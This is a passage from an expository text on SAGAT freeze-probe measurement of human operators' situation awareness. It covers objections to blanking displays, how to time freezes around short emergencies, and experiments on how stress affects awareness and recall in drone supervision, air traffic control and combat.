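If SAGAT answers depend on memory, people with better memories will score higher even if they understand the situation no better. Durso, Bleckley and Dattel (2006), as described by de Winter and colleagues, used cognitive tests to predict how well 89 people performed at air traffic control. Once the statistical model contained those tests, SAGAT scores improved its predictions too little to be included. This is a serious problem for selecting operators by their SAGAT scores, but it matters less for comparing two displays if the same people use both, since each person's memory is then the same in both conditions.

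### The objections of de Winter and colleagues

De Winter and colleagues list six objections to SAGAT, which they think apply to every method that freezes the task. Two are familiar objections, that memory fades before the operator has answered and that the freeze changes how operators continue the task. Endsley answers both with her two 1995 experiments. De Winter and colleagues add that memory is also selective, since people remember best what was most recent and familiar, which may not be what was most relevant.

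They also object that the freeze takes operators out of the situation it is supposed to measure their awareness of. Operators fill in a form or tap a screen, minutes apart and separately from their actual work, so their answers reflect their experience only indirectly. Peter Hancock, who co-wrote the paper, defined awareness with Kip Smith as consciousness directed at the environment, and the objection is strongest for readers who accept that definition. For Endsley, awareness is a state of knowledge, which a person can report after the activity has stopped.

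Another objection is that SAGAT samples awareness at a few moments, while awareness changes continuously. Three freezes in a 25-minute task give an imprecise estimate of its average level and almost no information about its rises and falls, which could show how a particular alarm or message affected the operator. Endsley replies that random freezes sample busy and quiet periods fairly, and that she knows of no limit on their number. More freezes do make the estimate of the average more precise, but each one interrupts the operator again, which strengthens the objection about resuming the task.

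The objection about automatic processing is more fundamental because it concerns knowledge that people use but can't report. Experienced drivers change gear without thinking about it. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, but they can't help reading the word, which slows them down when it names a different colour. An experienced drone supervisor might similarly slow a drone as its icon nears the edge of the building, without consciously registering which drone it was. If the simulation froze a second later, she could give the wrong drone number, and SAGAT would count her as unaware although she had just responded correctly. This error would mostly affect experts, because practice makes such responses automatic.

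Endsley acknowledged this possibility but thought it a small threat, for reasons that de Winter and colleagues summarise as follows:

- Operators can retrieve information from long-term memory even if they processed it automatically.
- Multiple-choice answers make it easier to retrieve than open questions do.
- Participants know that queries are coming, which helps them to memorise and recall.

The argument from long-term memory is open to Fracker's worry, because a driver who says that the car is in fourth gear may be working this out from its speed. Recognising an answer is usually easier than producing one, so the argument from multiple choice holds for queries that offer a choice, but not every SAGAT query does. Endsley's air traffic controllers had to mark aircraft on an empty map. The argument from expectation is hard to reconcile with her own study of the threat of a stop. If knowing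 about the queries makes people memorise more, the queries change how operators use the displays, and she cannot also conclude that her pilots were not preparing. She could still say that the extra memorising does not affect kills and losses, but the scores would then overstate what operators know in ordinary work.

Sarter and Woods had complained of the opposite error, that operators can get credit on a query for knowledge they would never have used. SAGAT is open to both errors, and the total score doesn't show which is more common. Researchers can look for both by comparing the answers with the operator's last actions before the freeze. If an operator steered drone 4 away from the wall and then said that no drone was close to it, the wrong answer probably reflects her memory or her access to her own thinking more than her awareness.

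### Information that operators leave on the display

The last objection matters most for people who supervise machines through screens. Operators do not try to remember everything they need, because their equipment displays much of it. *How a cockpit remembers its speeds* (1995) by Edwin Hutchins, which de Winter and colleagues cite, describes how airline crews set small markers on the rim of the airspeed dial to show the speeds at which they must change the wing settings during an approach. The pilots can then compare the needle with a marker instead of keeping the numbers in mind. A researcher who blanked the panel and asked for the speeds might conclude that the crew were unaware of them.

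Walker and colleagues (2009) compared ways for people in different places to plan an operation together. Some had only a voice link, while others had video or a data link. SAGAT scores were worse with richer media. De Winter and colleagues point out that a designer who trusted these scores could have chosen the voice link and given planners less information. Stanton, Salmon and Walker (2015) attributed the result to people having less to remember when their tools hold the information. Chiappe, Strybel and Vu (2015) called SAGAT inappropriate for measuring awareness because blank screens cut operators off from information they normally get by looking.

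The lower scores in Walker's study could reflect a real loss of awareness as well as a memory effect. Video and data links give people more to attend to, and planners who had to divide their attention may have understood the plan less well. Asking the same questions with the displays left on could have distinguished the two explanations, because people who had left the information on the displays instead of memorizing it would have found it quickly.

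A simple model shows when blanking the displays gives the wrong answer. Let p be the probability that an operator remembers a fact, and let q be the probability that, if she does not remember it, she can find it on the display in time. The probability that she has the fact when she needs it is

A = p + (1 − p)q

SAGAT estimates p, the share of information that operators remember, and not A, the share they either remember or can find in time. Suppose the old status board in the drone control room is so hard to read that supervisors memorise battery levels. They remember 60 per cent of them and find only 30 per cent of the others in time, so A is 0.72. The new board is clear, so they remember only 40 per cent but can find 95 per cent of the rest, which raises A to 0.97. The SAGAT score falls from 60 to 40 per cent even though the new board is better.

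The comparison reverses if the display fails or the operator has no time to look at it. Then q is zero, A equals p, and SAGAT's ranking is correct. In the lost-signal example, the supervisor can still find battery levels on the board in a second or two, so blanking the screen takes away information she would have had. In the same emergency, the map no longer shows where drone 4 is, so she has to rely on her memory and the camera, and a blank screen creates roughly the condition she already faces. Researchers can sort their queries into these two kinds before a study by asking whether the display would still show the right answer and whether the operator would have time to read it.

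Endsley's model offers a partial defence of the blank screen. Operators have to do the understanding and projection themselves, so blanking the screen should affect their answers about these less than their answers about numbers. Few displays, for example, show which drones will hit a wall if nobody acts. This defence weakens as displays improve, since a good one may calculate this and let the supervisor read off the answer. But better displays do not always lower scores. In the air traffic study, the new radar display raised controllers' scores on whether aircraft were following instructions, even though they had to answer from memory. Seeing what each aircraft was aiming for had evidently helped them form a judgement, which they remembered when the screen went blank.

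Researchers who suspect that operators are relying on the display can leave it frozen but visible at a random half of the stops and record how long each answer takes. If two operators answer wrongly when the screen is blank, but one answers correctly within two seconds when it is visible while the other is still searching after 20, only the first knows where to look. Accuracy alone would not distinguish them if the slower operator eventually found the right answer.

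## Why randomly timed questions miss short emergencies

Endsley wants freezes to fall at random so that operators cannot prepare for them. But the shorter an event is, the less likely a random freeze is to fall during it, and emergencies are usually short. Most of the answers will therefore be about routine flight, even in an experiment meant to show how operators cope when something goes wrong.

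### What random timing catches

Suppose a supervisor flies a 20-minute trial with three freezes, all after the fifth minute, and one of her drones develops a fault that lasts one minute. The freezes can fall anywhere in a 15-minute window, of which the emergency fills one fifteenth. With k freezes in a window of W minutes, the average number that land in an emergency lasting d minutes is

n = k × d / W

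Here n is 3 × 1/15, or 0.2, so a freeze falls during the emergency in about one trial in five. If twelve supervisors flew one trial each, a query asked at every freeze would get an average of 2.4 answers during the emergency, with a 7 per cent chance of getting none. Reaching 30 answers, the lower end of Endsley's range, would take 150 trials for each display, or 300 if the computer drew only half the queries at each freeze.

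| Length of emergency | Share of the window | Freezes landing in it per trial | Answers per query from 12 trials | Trials needed for 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1/90 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 900 |
| 16 seconds (the drifting drone) | 1/56 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 563 |
| 1 minute | 1/15 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 150 |
| 10 minutes | 2/3 | 2 | 24 | 15 |

Random timing works well for a ten-minute emergency, such as a slow battery problem across the fleet. But because the freezes are spread evenly over the ten minutes, the first minute, when the supervisor has to notice and identify the problem, still gets an average of only 0.2 freezes per trial.

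Ten freezes per trial would cut the number of trials needed for a one-minute emergency from 150 to 45. But if each freeze lasted two minutes, the supervisor would spend as much time answering questions as flying.

Averaging over the whole trial then obscures the few answers collected during an emergency. Suppose supervisors with the old status board answer 80 per cent of queries correctly in routine flight but only 40 per cent during a one-minute emergency, while supervisors with a new board score 80 per cent throughout. The new board doubles the score during the emergency, yet the trial averages are 80 per cent with the new board and 77.3 per cent with the old. Using the arcsine transformation and assuming independent answers, an experiment would need about 3,700 answers per board, from more than 1,200 trials with each, for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

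In her chapter of Garland and Endsley, Endsley suggests stratifying the data, which means analysing critical and uneventful moments separately. In this example, comparing only the answers from the emergency, 40 against 80 per cent, takes about 22 answers per board instead of 3,700. But with random timing, an average of only 0.2 freezes per trial fall in the emergency, so collecting 22 answers still takes 110 trials per board. With one freeze placed in every emergency, it would take 22.

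### Early faults and quick recoveries

However many trials are run, randomly timed freezes won't catch an emergency in the first few minutes, because Endsley's informal rule forbids freezes then. Yet real supervisors often take over from colleagues in the middle of an operation, and a drone can lose its signal 90 seconds later. Air traffic control offers some evidence that handovers matter. *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) cites an analysis of cases in which US controllers let aircraft come too close together. About 3 per cent involved a poor briefing when one controller relieved another. The share is small, but researchers who want to study emergencies just after a handover will have to break the rule in separate trials that open with one.

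A supervisor can also lose track of a drone and find it again between two freezes. Suppose drone 4 loses its signal at 12:00 and drifts away from the building, and she takes 40 seconds to locate it by camera. If the freezes fall at 11:30 and 13:10, she will score as fully aware, the same as a colleague who never lost the drone. If a freeze falls at 12:20 instead, she will score as unaware, and the score won't show that she was 20 seconds from recovering. The freeze also gives her two minutes to think about drone 4, so her next score is weak evidence of how she would have recovered without the interruption.

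It takes at least three measurements, before, during and after, to see one person lose awareness and regain it. De Winter and colleagues object that SAGAT samples too rarely. Endsley's rule allows samples no closer than a minute apart. By the Nyquist rule of signal processing, samples that far apart can track only rises and falls that take more than two minutes to complete, so they cannot track a 40-second lapse.

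### Freezing on purpose during the event

Experimenters can instead use an event-triggered freeze, timed to coincide with the fault, so that every trial yields an answer about the emergency. Xu and colleagues scheduled two of the three freezes in their seven-minute drone missions during satellite-signal errors. But operators may learn that freezes coincide with faults, take hints from the questions, or use the pause to think.

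The pause distorts results most when the emergency is very short. Suppose the simulation pauses for two minutes, eight seconds after the drone loses its signal, when it is halfway to the glass wall. The supervisor can now work out what the alert means, as Fracker feared, but she may forget the drone's exact distance from the wall. Her scores could then show poor perception and good projection, even though before the pause she had read the distance correctly and had not yet thought ahead. She also returns to the simulation with a plan and eight seconds left, so how she handles the rest of the emergency is no longer evidence of how she would have coped without the pause.

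In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) had thirty people work with a robot dog in a cluttered room that stood in for a disaster site. Half saw the robot's position and route through an augmented-reality headset, which overlays graphics on the real surroundings, and half saw the same information on a phone. A researcher stopped the task at three set points: when a remote-controlled car shot across the participant's path, when an obstacle at head height lay ahead, and when a stranger walked in. At each stop, participants answered three questions about the surroundings and three about the robot.

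Every participant answered questions about every hazard because each of the three stops coincided with one. With randomly timed freezes, it would take 450 trials of 20 minutes each to get 15 answers about a ten-second hazard. Each person did the task only once, so nobody could learn from earlier trials that the stops coincided with hazards, although they might have noticed it during the task.

The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. The first question about the car was which direction it was moving, so participants who had missed the car learned from the question that there had been one. At the third stop, one question was whether another person was entering the area and the next was what that person was doing, so the second question revealed the answer to the first. A neutral question, such as whether anything had crossed the participant's path, would have separated those who noticed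 the car from those who guessed a direction.

The headset improved awareness of the robot at the first stop, where 13 of 15 people using it knew the robot's position, compared with 7 of 15 using the phone. The difference is significant (chi-square 5.4), but the usual correction for small tables lowers the statistic to 3.75, just short of the threshold. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the nine questions about the surroundings. With 15 people in each group, the headset would have had to raise a score from 50 to about 93 per cent to have a four-in-five chance of showing a significant difference. Event-triggered freezes got an answer from everyone, but the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect on awareness of hazards.

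Endsley and Rodgers timed freezes around real errors. They replayed radar recordings of 14 occasions on which controllers had let aircraft come too close together, and 20 working controllers watched three replays each. Each replay began ten minutes before the error and froze two minutes before it and again at the moment it happened. The controllers knew the replays would freeze but not when.

The controllers' awareness did not differ significantly between the two stops (F(13, 98) = 1.55), but they rated their workload clearly higher at the error. Endsley and Rodgers could not say whether high workload had caused the errors or seeing an error had raised the ratings. The order of the stops could also explain the higher ratings, because the stop at the error always came second. Controllers who noticed the timing in one replay could also have expected it in the next.

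The questions may also have helped the controllers. At the first stop, two minutes before the error, they had to name the pairs of aircraft that had come too close or would do so on their present courses. This was a strong hint to watch for a conflict when the replay resumed, and it could have raised their awareness at the second stop. Across both stops, controllers named 86 per cent of the real conflicts, but the scoring ignored wrong answers, so a cautious controller could list many pairs without lowering their score.

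In *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) also tied questions to events, and varied whether people answered them during or after the drive. The 134 students in the analysis played a phone game while a simulated car drove itself past five hazards, including an accident, a traffic jam and an animal on the road. Half wore an armband whose vibration patterns signalled which hazard was coming. They identified 4.3 of the five hazards on average, compared with 3.3 for the others.

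However, the two groups answered the questions at different moments. For students with the armband, the screen went blank 20 seconds before the hazard and five seconds after the vibration. For the others, it stayed on until one second before the car began to react. The students with the armband did better despite having less chance to see the hazard on the road, which suggests that the cue helped. But they also answered right after a coded signal they had just learned, so their scores partly reflect memory for the code. Freezing the screen at the same distance from the hazard for both groups would have been fairer.

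Whether people answered questions during or after the drive made no significant difference to the number of hazards they identified, but it did affect where they looked. Among students with the armband, those who expected to answer afterwards looked up at the road about 50 times, compared with 22 times for those questioned during the drive. Pandey suggests that the first group was trying to memorise events.

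Pandey also had too few answers, despite arranging the events. Each SAGAT query was drawn at random and appeared between 30 and 80 times over the whole experiment, so some queries had fewer than ten answers in at least one of the four conditions. The question of which hazard was coming appeared every time, and there the armband helped significantly with four of the five hazards. On the randomly drawn queries, it helped significantly with only one or two hazards at each level of awareness. Pandey attributes this to the small number of answers. The vibration also stood for the hazard itself, so it may have helped more with naming the hazard than with understanding it.

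### Disturbances slow enough to sample

SAGAT suits nuclear plants better, because many of their faults develop over minutes or hours. SACRI, Collier and Follesø's version of SAGAT (in Garland and Endsley), has 105 questions, three about each of 35 quantities in the plant. Operators say how each quantity has changed recently, how it compares with normal, and how it will develop over the next few minutes.

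A typical scenario lasts about two hours and contains several disturbances of varying severity. The researchers freeze the simulator at preselected points that the operators cannot predict. At each stop, the operators turn away from the displays and answer 12 questions. A computer draws the questions at random but spreads them evenly over the plant's processes and the three time frames.

The score, A′, combines the hit rate H (the share of real changes reported) with the false-alarm rate F (the share of unchanged quantities reported as changed). Collier and Follesø do not print the formula, but the standard one, for H at least as large as F, is

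A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

An A′ of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose five of the 12 quantities have changed, and an operator reports four of them plus two of the seven that have not. Then H is 0.8, F is 0.29 and A′ is 0.84. If she had missed one more change, A′ would have been 0.74. Because one answer can move the score by a tenth, a single stop gives little information about one person.

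In one of the Halden experiments, with six members of the research staff, A′ was lower immediately after a disturbance began than immediately before (t = 2.24, p < 0.05). In another, with two licensed reactor operators, scores fell as the disturbances became more difficult. So freezes can detect a drop in awareness within a scenario. But the samples are tiny, and the drop has another possible explanation. Few quantities are changing before a disturbance, so the hit rate depends on a handful of questions, while afterwards participants have more to keep track of.

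The Halden schedule works because the disturbances are long. If the 13 freezes of one scenario were spread evenly over two hours, about two would fall within a 20-minute disturbance, and the others would keep those two from standing out. With the same schedule, a freeze would fall within a sixteen-second signal loss in about one scenario out of 35.

### Hiding the pattern

For short emergencies, researchers have to time the freeze themselves and then disguise it. They add decoy freezes during uneventful periods so that operators don't take a blank screen as a sign that something has gone wrong. The questions must not reveal the emergency either, so "Which drones have lost their signal?" should also come up at the decoys, with "none" among the possible answers.

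Decoys do nothing to stop operators from learning that a fault means questions are coming. This is the more harmful lesson, because a supervisor who has learned it will memorise the screen when she should be saving the drone. To prevent it, some emergencies have to run to the end without a freeze. Trials with no emergency at all are useful as well, since otherwise operators will spend every trial waiting for one. Each supervisor could fly four trials in random order:

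| Trials | Emergency | Freezes |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | One during the emergency, two at random times outside it |
| One | One | Three at random times outside the emergency |
| Two | None | Three at random times |

Only one freeze in 12 then occurs during an emergency, and only half of the emergencies include a freeze. The uninterrupted emergency also shows how the supervisor performs without a pause to think. However, four trials yield only one answer per query about the emergency, so 30 answers take 30 supervisors and 120 trials. Random timing would need 150 trials for a one-minute emergency, which is hardly worse, but 900 for a ten-second one, where the disguised freeze is clearly the better choice.

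When an emergency lasts several minutes, researchers can keep random timing and analyse the answers by phase. For example, two freezes in each ten-minute emergency would give 120 answers over 60 trials, or an average of 30 for each of four equal phases.

The phases of an emergency should be defined by the time since onset, not by the operator's actions. Suppose half the supervisors fix a fault in 10 seconds and answer 90 per cent of queries correctly, while the other half take 50 seconds and answer 30 per cent correctly. The average across supervisors is 60 per cent. But if only random freezes during an unresolved fault are counted, five out of six will involve a slow supervisor, and the average score will be 40 per cent. Counting every answer from the first minute after onset, whether or not the supervisor has already fixed the fault, avoids this bias.

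The cleanest design for a very short emergency tests each person once, with a single fault. The simulation freezes after a delay that varies from person to person, and the trial ends there. Participants therefore cannot learn a pattern or resume the task with a plan they made during the freeze. They can still think during the freeze before they answer, so the most important question should come first, with a short time limit. If different participants' simulations froze at 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 seconds after the drone lost its signal, the scores would show how awareness develops over the emergency.

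This design needs 150 supervisors for one display, 30 at each of the five delays, and a score of 50 per cent from 30 people still has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. It also shows only the average course of awareness. If every supervisor lost track of the drone for five seconds, but at different moments spread evenly over a 20-second emergency, about 75 per cent would be aware of it at any given delay. The curve would be flat and would not show that every supervisor had lost the drone and found it again.

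## Experiments on stress and situation awareness

SAGAT can question an operator in the middle of a simulated emergency by freezing the simulation. The operator may be under stress by then, which could change what she knows, how well she can report it, or both. Researchers understand these effects less well than one might expect, partly because research ethics limit how much they can frighten volunteers.

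They also disagree about what stress is. Staal (2004), in *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance*, a review for NASA, adopts the psychologist Joseph McGrath's definition, which includes perceived demands, the perceived ability to cope, and how much coping matters to the person. The supervisor with sixteen seconds to save a drone above a busy pavement faces all three. A difficult computer task creates the demand, and perhaps the doubt about coping, but a volunteer loses almost nothing by failing.

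### What stress can do to each level of awareness

The best-known effect is attentional narrowing, in which people concentrate on a few prominent cues and neglect the rest. This mainly threatens Level 1. The supervisor may stare at drone 4's camera picture and stop checking the other nine drones. *Learning about stress from building, drilling and flying* (Dijkstra, Renden and colleagues, 2021), a review of 15 studies of teams under stress, reports that nuclear power plant crew members named a narrowed focus as a cause of poor coordination. This evidence comes from the crews' own accounts, and nobody measured what they had stopped looking at.

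Narrowing can also affect how people combine information they have already seen. Yates, Klatzky and Young, in *Cognitive Performance Under Stress*, describe an experiment by Rothstein (1986) in which students learned to predict a number from the heights of two bars. Half then had to answer within six seconds, and this group began to weight the bars less evenly. Both bars were in plain view, so the deadline apparently changed how the students used the information. A supervisor in a hurry might likewise judge the danger to a drone mainly from its distance to a wall and give too little weight to the wind.

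Stress may also reduce working memory, which people need for understanding and projection (Levels 2 and 3). The usual explanation is that worry takes up some of its limited capacity. A supervisor who is picturing a drone falling on pedestrians has less capacity left to combine its drift, its distance from the wall and the time it takes to respond to a command. In an experiment with 54 student teams, included in Dijkstra and colleagues' review, Ellis and colleagues (2011) found that time pressure made team members' mental models less accurate. The teams also shared information less well, so reduced individual memory may not explain the less accurate models.

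A stressed person may also commit too early to one explanation. Keinan (1987) gave 101 students decision problems on a computer, with no time limit, and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students more often chose an answer before looking at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. Since time was unlimited, the threat itself must have cut their search short. In the drone example, the supervisor might decide that a gust is pushing drone 4 and never consider that it has lost its position signal. She would then interpret each later sign using the wrong model, as Endsley warned. Dijkstra and colleagues also report that flight crews behaved rigidly when facing an unexpected and ambiguous situation, although that study covered only ten crews and the reviewers rated its evidence as poor.

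Catherwood (2022), in *Situation awareness and habitual or resting bias*, suggests that pressure brings out habits that differ from person to person. She used simulated fire incidents to look for characteristic biases in how fire and rescue staff accept information. Some people accept little of the available information and miss things, while others accept a great deal and raise false alarms. If stress strengthens these habits, it could make one supervisor overlook a drifting drone and another see drift where there is none. The group's average score might then barely change, even though both supervisors had become worse at the job.

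### Misplaced confidence

An operator who has lost track of a drone has no reason to look for it if she is wrongly sure of its position. Researchers therefore measure overconfidence by asking people how confident they are in each answer and subtracting the percentage they got right from their average confidence. Suppose a calm supervisor is 80 per cent confident on average and gets 75 per cent right, but under stress she is 78 per cent confident and gets only 55 per cent right. Her overconfidence has risen from 5 to 23 percentage points. Stress can thus produce overconfidence without making people more confident, because accuracy falls faster than confidence.

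Price and LaFiandra (2017), in *The perception of team engagement reduces stress induced situation awareness overconfidence*, studied 18 army teams exposed to emotional stressors. According to Dijkstra and colleagues' summary, stress reduced the teams' objectively measured situation awareness and may have left them overconfident about it. Teams whose members felt engaged with each other were less overconfident and took fewer risks.

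Dijkstra and colleagues classed the study as cross-sectional and rated its evidence as poor. A cross-sectional study compares people as they are, so it can't establish whether engagement reduced overconfidence or whether teams with a realistic view of their own knowledge also worked together better. The title makes a causal claim that this design can't support. The study also tested teams whose members could correct each other. A lone supervisor of ten drones has nobody to point out that a map icon is old, so her overconfidence might last longer, but the study can't establish this.

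Some overconfidence comes from the difficulty of the question. Sulistyawati, Wickens and Chui (2011), in *Prediction in Situation Awareness*, gave SAGAT queries to 16 military fighter pilots in simulated air combat and asked how confident they were. The pilots were least accurate, and most overconfident, about what would happen next. If stress makes every query harder, overconfidence will probably rise too. To separate the effect of stress from that of difficulty, researchers could compare stressed and calm operators on queries that both groups answer equally accurately. Hamilton, Mancuso and colleagues, in *Skilled and Unaware*, also measured actual and perceived knowledge of the situation separately, because they expected the two to affect team performance jointly.

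### When stress helps or makes no difference

Narrowing is useful when the neglected cues don't matter. The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook argued in 1959 that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues people use, and that they drop the irrelevant ones first. For sixteen seconds, the supervisor is right to ignore photographic coverage and watch drone 4. But narrowing becomes dangerous later in the emergency. If she is still watching only drone 4 two minutes later, the drone that had two minutes of battery left will be falling.

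A total SAGAT score can hide an improvement in awareness of the drone that most needs attention. Suppose that a calm supervisor of ten drones knows 70 per cent of the facts about each. Under stress, she knows everything about drone 4, which is about to crash, and half the facts about each of the others. Her total score falls from 70 to 55 per cent, although she knows more about drone 4. Researchers can show this improvement by reporting scores for the affected drone separately.

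Many writers expect moderate stress to help performance and severe stress to harm it. Staal traces this idea to Yerkes and Dodson (1908), who gave mice electric shocks for entering a black passage instead of a white one and counted the attempts they needed to learn the difference. Later writers generalized the results into a law that performance peaks at moderate arousal. An experiment that compares only calm and stressed people cannot refute this law. If stress improved performance, the participants must have started below the peak, and if it worsened performance, they must have gone past it. If nothing changed, they may have moved from one side of the peak to the other. A serious test needs at least three levels of stress and a prediction made beforehand.

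Awareness can also cause stress. Yates and colleagues point out that a surgical attendant who hasn't noticed that a heart monitor is failing will feel no stress, because he perceives no threat. The same is true of a supervisor who has missed an alert. In a study that only correlated heart rate with SAGAT scores, the calmest supervisors could include both the most capable and the least aware. To find out how stress affects awareness, researchers have to randomly assign people to stressful and calm conditions.

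Training probably changes the effect of stress as well. *Toward Understanding Development of Team Resilience during Stress Exposure Training* (2022) describes an experiment by Johnston and colleagues (2019) in which soldiers practised in increasingly stressful conditions. Their squads treated casualties better than control squads, and observers saw more behaviour that indicated awareness. The control squads had only one day of standard tactical training, so extra practice may explain part of the difference. Observers' ratings don't depend on the soldiers' memory, but a soldier can be aware of something without showing it.

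### Soldiers under fire

The most intense stressor in this group of studies was a gunfight with painful but non-lethal ammunition. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021) studied 24 male US soldiers and marines on a close-combat course. In pairs, they shot at each other with modified service pistols in repeated bouts. Sessions lasted 28 minutes on average, including nearly five minutes of shooting, and the average participant was hit 69 times. The level of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva rose from 0.13 to 0.83 micrograms per decilitre, though exertion and pain probably contributed as well as fear.

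After the session, Biggs and colleagues asked the men how long it had lasted, how many rounds they had fired and how many times they had been hit. They had not warned the men about these questions.

| Estimate | Average error just afterwards | Average error a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the session (actual average 28 minutes) | 12.8 minutes too short | 16.7 minutes too short |
| Rounds fired | 9 too few (not significant) | 33 too few |
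| Hits received (actual average 69) | 43 too few | 41 too few |

The experiment by Biggs and colleagues cannot show that awareness fell under direct fire, as they concluded, because nobody made the same estimates after a calm session. People who don't know that they will have to count or time something often get it badly wrong even without stress. The men also fired at each other for only about five minutes, so even if they had forgotten all of it, about eight of the 13 minutes missing from their time estimates must have come from the breaks, when they received instructions and fresh ammunition.

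The better evidence for an effect of stress is that men who underestimated more also had larger rises in cortisol. After allowing for marksmanship, the underestimates explained another 13 per cent of the variation in the cortisol response (p = 0.05). With 24 people, a couple of unusual participants could produce such a result. If stress was the cause, it could have disturbed what the men noticed, how they stored it or how they recalled it minutes later.

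Before the course, seven of the 24 men had shot an unarmed role player in a separate exercise, and these seven later underestimated more than the others. Biggs and colleagues calculated that an underestimate one standard deviation larger than average was associated with 93 times the odds of having shot an unarmed person. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.7 to more than 5,000, so the data give almost no indication of how strong the link is.

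After the course, nobody shot an unarmed role player. Biggs and colleagues compared the two exercises with McNemar's test, which uses only the people whose behaviour changed. The statistic they report, 15.06, matches the formula's result for the 17 men who held their fire both times. Using the seven who changed instead gives 5.1, which is still significant. The men might have improved just from repeating the exercise, and the study had no control group to test this.

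The study resembles a drone emergency in intensity, but the tasks have little in common. A drone supervisor is in no physical danger and must keep track of several distant machines, whereas the men each had one opponent in front of them and did not need to know the number of hits to win. Endsley defines situation awareness in terms of what matters to a person's goals, so a soldier who lost count of the hits while correctly tracking his opponent may not have lost any important awareness.

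### Stress in the laboratory

Murray, Yanagi and colleagues (2010) found no effect of stress on thinking in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Cognitive Performance*, a pilot study for the US Navy. They tested 67 people and analysed data from 64, all men aged 18 to 30. One group solved arithmetic problems against the clock, and another played an infantry soldier in a combat simulation, each in two six-minute sessions. They told about half of these men that their performance was surprisingly poor. A control group read instead. Everyone then took nine computer tests of memory, reasoning, vigilance and reaction time.

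The stressed groups reported much more stress than the control group, but their speed and accuracy on the tests did not differ significantly from the control group's. With 43 stressed participants and 21 controls, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation or larger. That is a large effect for a mild stressor, so the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

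Timing may have mattered even more. The men took the tests after the stressful task had ended, whereas a supervisor has to think during the emergency. The men's stress also faded as they worked through the long series of tests. Murray and colleagues examined the first test by itself, when stress should have been highest, and again found no effect. They attributed the lack of an effect to the length of the tests, their decision to compare different people instead of testing each person twice, and the mildness of the stressor, which the ethics board had limited.

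The study also has little bearing on supervision because its tests asked participants to match symbols or react to a target, and none required them to follow a changing situation. Stress could leave each of these abilities almost intact and still disrupt how an operator uses them together.

In *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues (2025) came closer to control-room conditions. They wanted a task that would represent work such as remote ship operation without requiring trained operators. Thirty people, mostly students, played three four-minute games of Tetris, one easy, one hard, and one that became steadily harder. Five alarms sounded in each game, and players had to switch them off as quickly as possible. The best performer would win a gift certificate.

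Players lost and had to restart between five and six times on average in the hard game, compared with less than once in the easy one. They rated their workload at 4.5 out of 7 in the hard game and 3.4 in the easy one, and their stress at 4.4 and 3.2. But skin conductance, a measure of sweating, did not differ between the games. Neither did most heart measures, although two of them suggested more stress in the second half of the game that became harder.

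Dybvik and colleagues concluded that the harder environment raised cognitive load but not physiological stress, though the brain measures were mixed. Electrical activity at the back of the head pointed to higher load in the first minute of the hard game. One of the two blood-oxygen signals from the front of the brain pointed to higher load in the hard game, but the other pointed to higher load in the easy one. As the third game became harder, activation tended to fall, possibly because players gave up. The prize and the alarms may have kept players alert in all three games, leaving little room for the heart and skin measures to rise.

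The alarm result is the most relevant to supervision. Players switched off the alarms equally fast in every game, so the harder game did not make them slower to notice a sound they were expecting. But each alarm had only one meaning and needed only one response. When a drone loses its signal, the supervisor must also work out which drone it is, what has gone wrong and what will happen next. Tetris players act continuously, while a supervisor may have done nothing for half an hour before the alarm.

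In both laboratory studies, participants' self-rated stress did not match their bodily measures of stress. In the Navy study, self-rated stress had a correlation of only 0.05 with cortisol and 0.17 with heart rate. The mismatch is partly due to delay. Murray and colleagues cite an experiment in which cortisol took up to 24 minutes to respond to a stressor. A sixteen-second emergency would be over long before then, so the cortisol response can't explain what a supervisor fails to notice during it, though it could affect how well she remembers it later.

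Yates and colleagues wrote well before either study that it was impossible to say whether findings from laboratory stress generalise to severe stress. Laboratory stressors are almost harmless, as they should be, and volunteers who have given informed consent know roughly what to expect, so the experiments lack surprise, which may be the worst part of a real failure. Researchers have to hope that mild stress has the same kind of effect as severe stress, only smaller. One of the chapter's suggestions is to run experiments during stressful events that people have already chosen to undergo. For drone supervisors, a licensing test would be suitable, since failing it has real consequences.

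### When stress lowers the score but not awareness

An operator can answer a SAGAT query from memory only if she knew the fact when the screen went blank and can still recall it. Let a be the probability that she knew it, and r the probability that she recalls a fact she knew. If she never guesses correctly, her expected score is

S = a × r

Suppose supervisors are aware of 80 per cent of the facts whether they are calm or stressed. Calm supervisors recall 95 per cent of what they knew, but stressed supervisors recall only 80 per cent. The calm group scores 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 per cent, and the stressed group 0.80 × 0.80, or 64 per cent. Anyone who took these scores as a measure of awareness would conclude that stress reduced it by 12 points, although stress reduced only recall.

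The same scores would appear if recall stayed at 95 per cent and awareness fell from 80 to 67 per cent. Each condition has one score but two unknowns, awareness and recall, so the scores alone can't show which explanation is right. A larger sample would make the difference easier to detect but would not show its cause. With about 230 independent answers in each condition, the experiment has a four-in-five chance of finding a significant difference between 76 and 64 per cent. With 1,000, it is nearly certain to find one.

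Guessing narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. If supervisors who don't know or can't recall an answer choose correctly from four options a quarter of the time, the scores become 82 and 73 per cent.

Stress may lower SAGAT scores by impairing operators' memory rather than their awareness. Murray and colleagues cite a study that links higher cortisol, whether from stress or from a dose of the hormone, to worse memory for facts, which is the kind of memory SAGAT tests. Gugerty's driving experiments suggest that people forget during freezes even without stress, and stress might speed this up. If stressed operators were aware of a fact and then forgot it, they will also seem overconfident during the freeze, even though their confidence was justified a moment earlier.

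### Designs that separate awareness from recall

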